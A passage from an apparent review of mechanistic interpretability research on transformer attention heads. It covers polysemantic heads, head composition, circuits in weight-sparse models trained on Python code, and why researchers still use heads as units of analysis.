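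Another head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the parts of years, such as "1" and "776", and of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Its queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each job. These three jobs covered most of the examples they examined, but the description missed that the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 and not for later ones.

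Such a head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues point out that this doesn't require superposition. A neuron writes along one direction, so later components need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. But a head can write different results along different directions, and later components can read the one they need. An arrow out of the line-width head is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the direction.

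A third head shows how composition can make an attention pattern look meaningless. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features at the "a". The later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In 185 test sentences that listed four cities from a country and one from elsewhere, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

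When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The mismatch clearly matters, but it doesn't fully explain why Ivory Coast scored so high. The evidence for the earlier head's role comes from where it attends and what it writes, which is weaker evidence than patching the connection would provide.

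Luger and colleagues also suspect that some functions are spread over several heads in superposition, but they knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They want an example of a function that is hard to recognise in any single head but clear in a group. By that standard, Anthropic's replacement experiments are only indirect evidence.

### Circuits in models trained to be sparse

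A different approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

They then used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on code. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance. The nodes were much smaller than heads: single neurons and single entries of the residual stream or of a head's queries, keys or values.

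Some of the circuits contain a chain of two heads. One such circuit tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token that gives its value, and a head in layer 6 later matches the name and retrieves the value. This is K-composition, as in induction. The researchers describe this circuit as only partly disentangled.

Another chain uses Q-composition to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A layer-2 head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, and a layer-4 head uses the average in its query to decide whether the list is nested. The same number of open brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. As expected, the complete sparse model closed long nested lists with too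 few brackets.

Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This suggests that they may use the same two-head chain, but the evidence isn't strong, because any mechanism whose signal fades in long texts would fail in the same way.

For a more direct comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect. These results show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways a bridge can translate, but not that the same connections produce it. The comparison is also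 limited because training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models have an understandable function on their own, but that this isn't true of dense models. The sparse circuits are therefore better treated as hypotheses about dense models. For example, path patching could test whether a dense model also tracks variable types through two heads. Sparse models can't realistically replace dense ones, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same ability.

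### Why researchers still use heads

Heads have an advantage over learned units because the architecture defines them. Two researchers studying GPT-2 small will agree on which weights belong to head 9.9, whereas two learned dictionaries of features may differ. Removing a head also removes exactly one term from the sum in the residual stream, with no reconstruction error. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how such interventions became a key method for testing causal claims about transformers.

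Some heads also have recurring roles. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads are universal across language models in their QK and OV matrices as well as their attention patterns. In the largest Pythia model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the circuits for rare and common words shared a core that included all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern. The same role need not appear in the same position, since the heads in middle layers vary most between training runs.

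Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in a forum discussion that heads can exhibit superposition, but that sufficiently important functions will tend to get their own head if the model has enough capacity. He thought a head with one dominant function and a few minor ones is good enough for much circuit research, because the minor functions should interfere only mildly. This is plausible for induction heads but less so for the line-width head, whose other functions are common in ordinary text.

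Heads are also small enough to help tell one task's circuit from another's. When Li and Subramani compared circuits for different tasks, the shared parts were mostly whole MLP layers, while heads appeared mainly in the parts that differed. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can both use the same layer without sharing any computation.

Researchers can keep these advantages and still allow for shared functions. They can test a chain by patching parallel heads together as well as one at a time, so that the other heads don't mask the effect. They can also patch only the directions that carry the proposed signal, as Merullo and colleagues did with single components of the S-inhibition heads. If the later head responds to those directions and not to the rest of the earlier head's output, the arrow between the two heads represents a specific function rather than everything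 they do.
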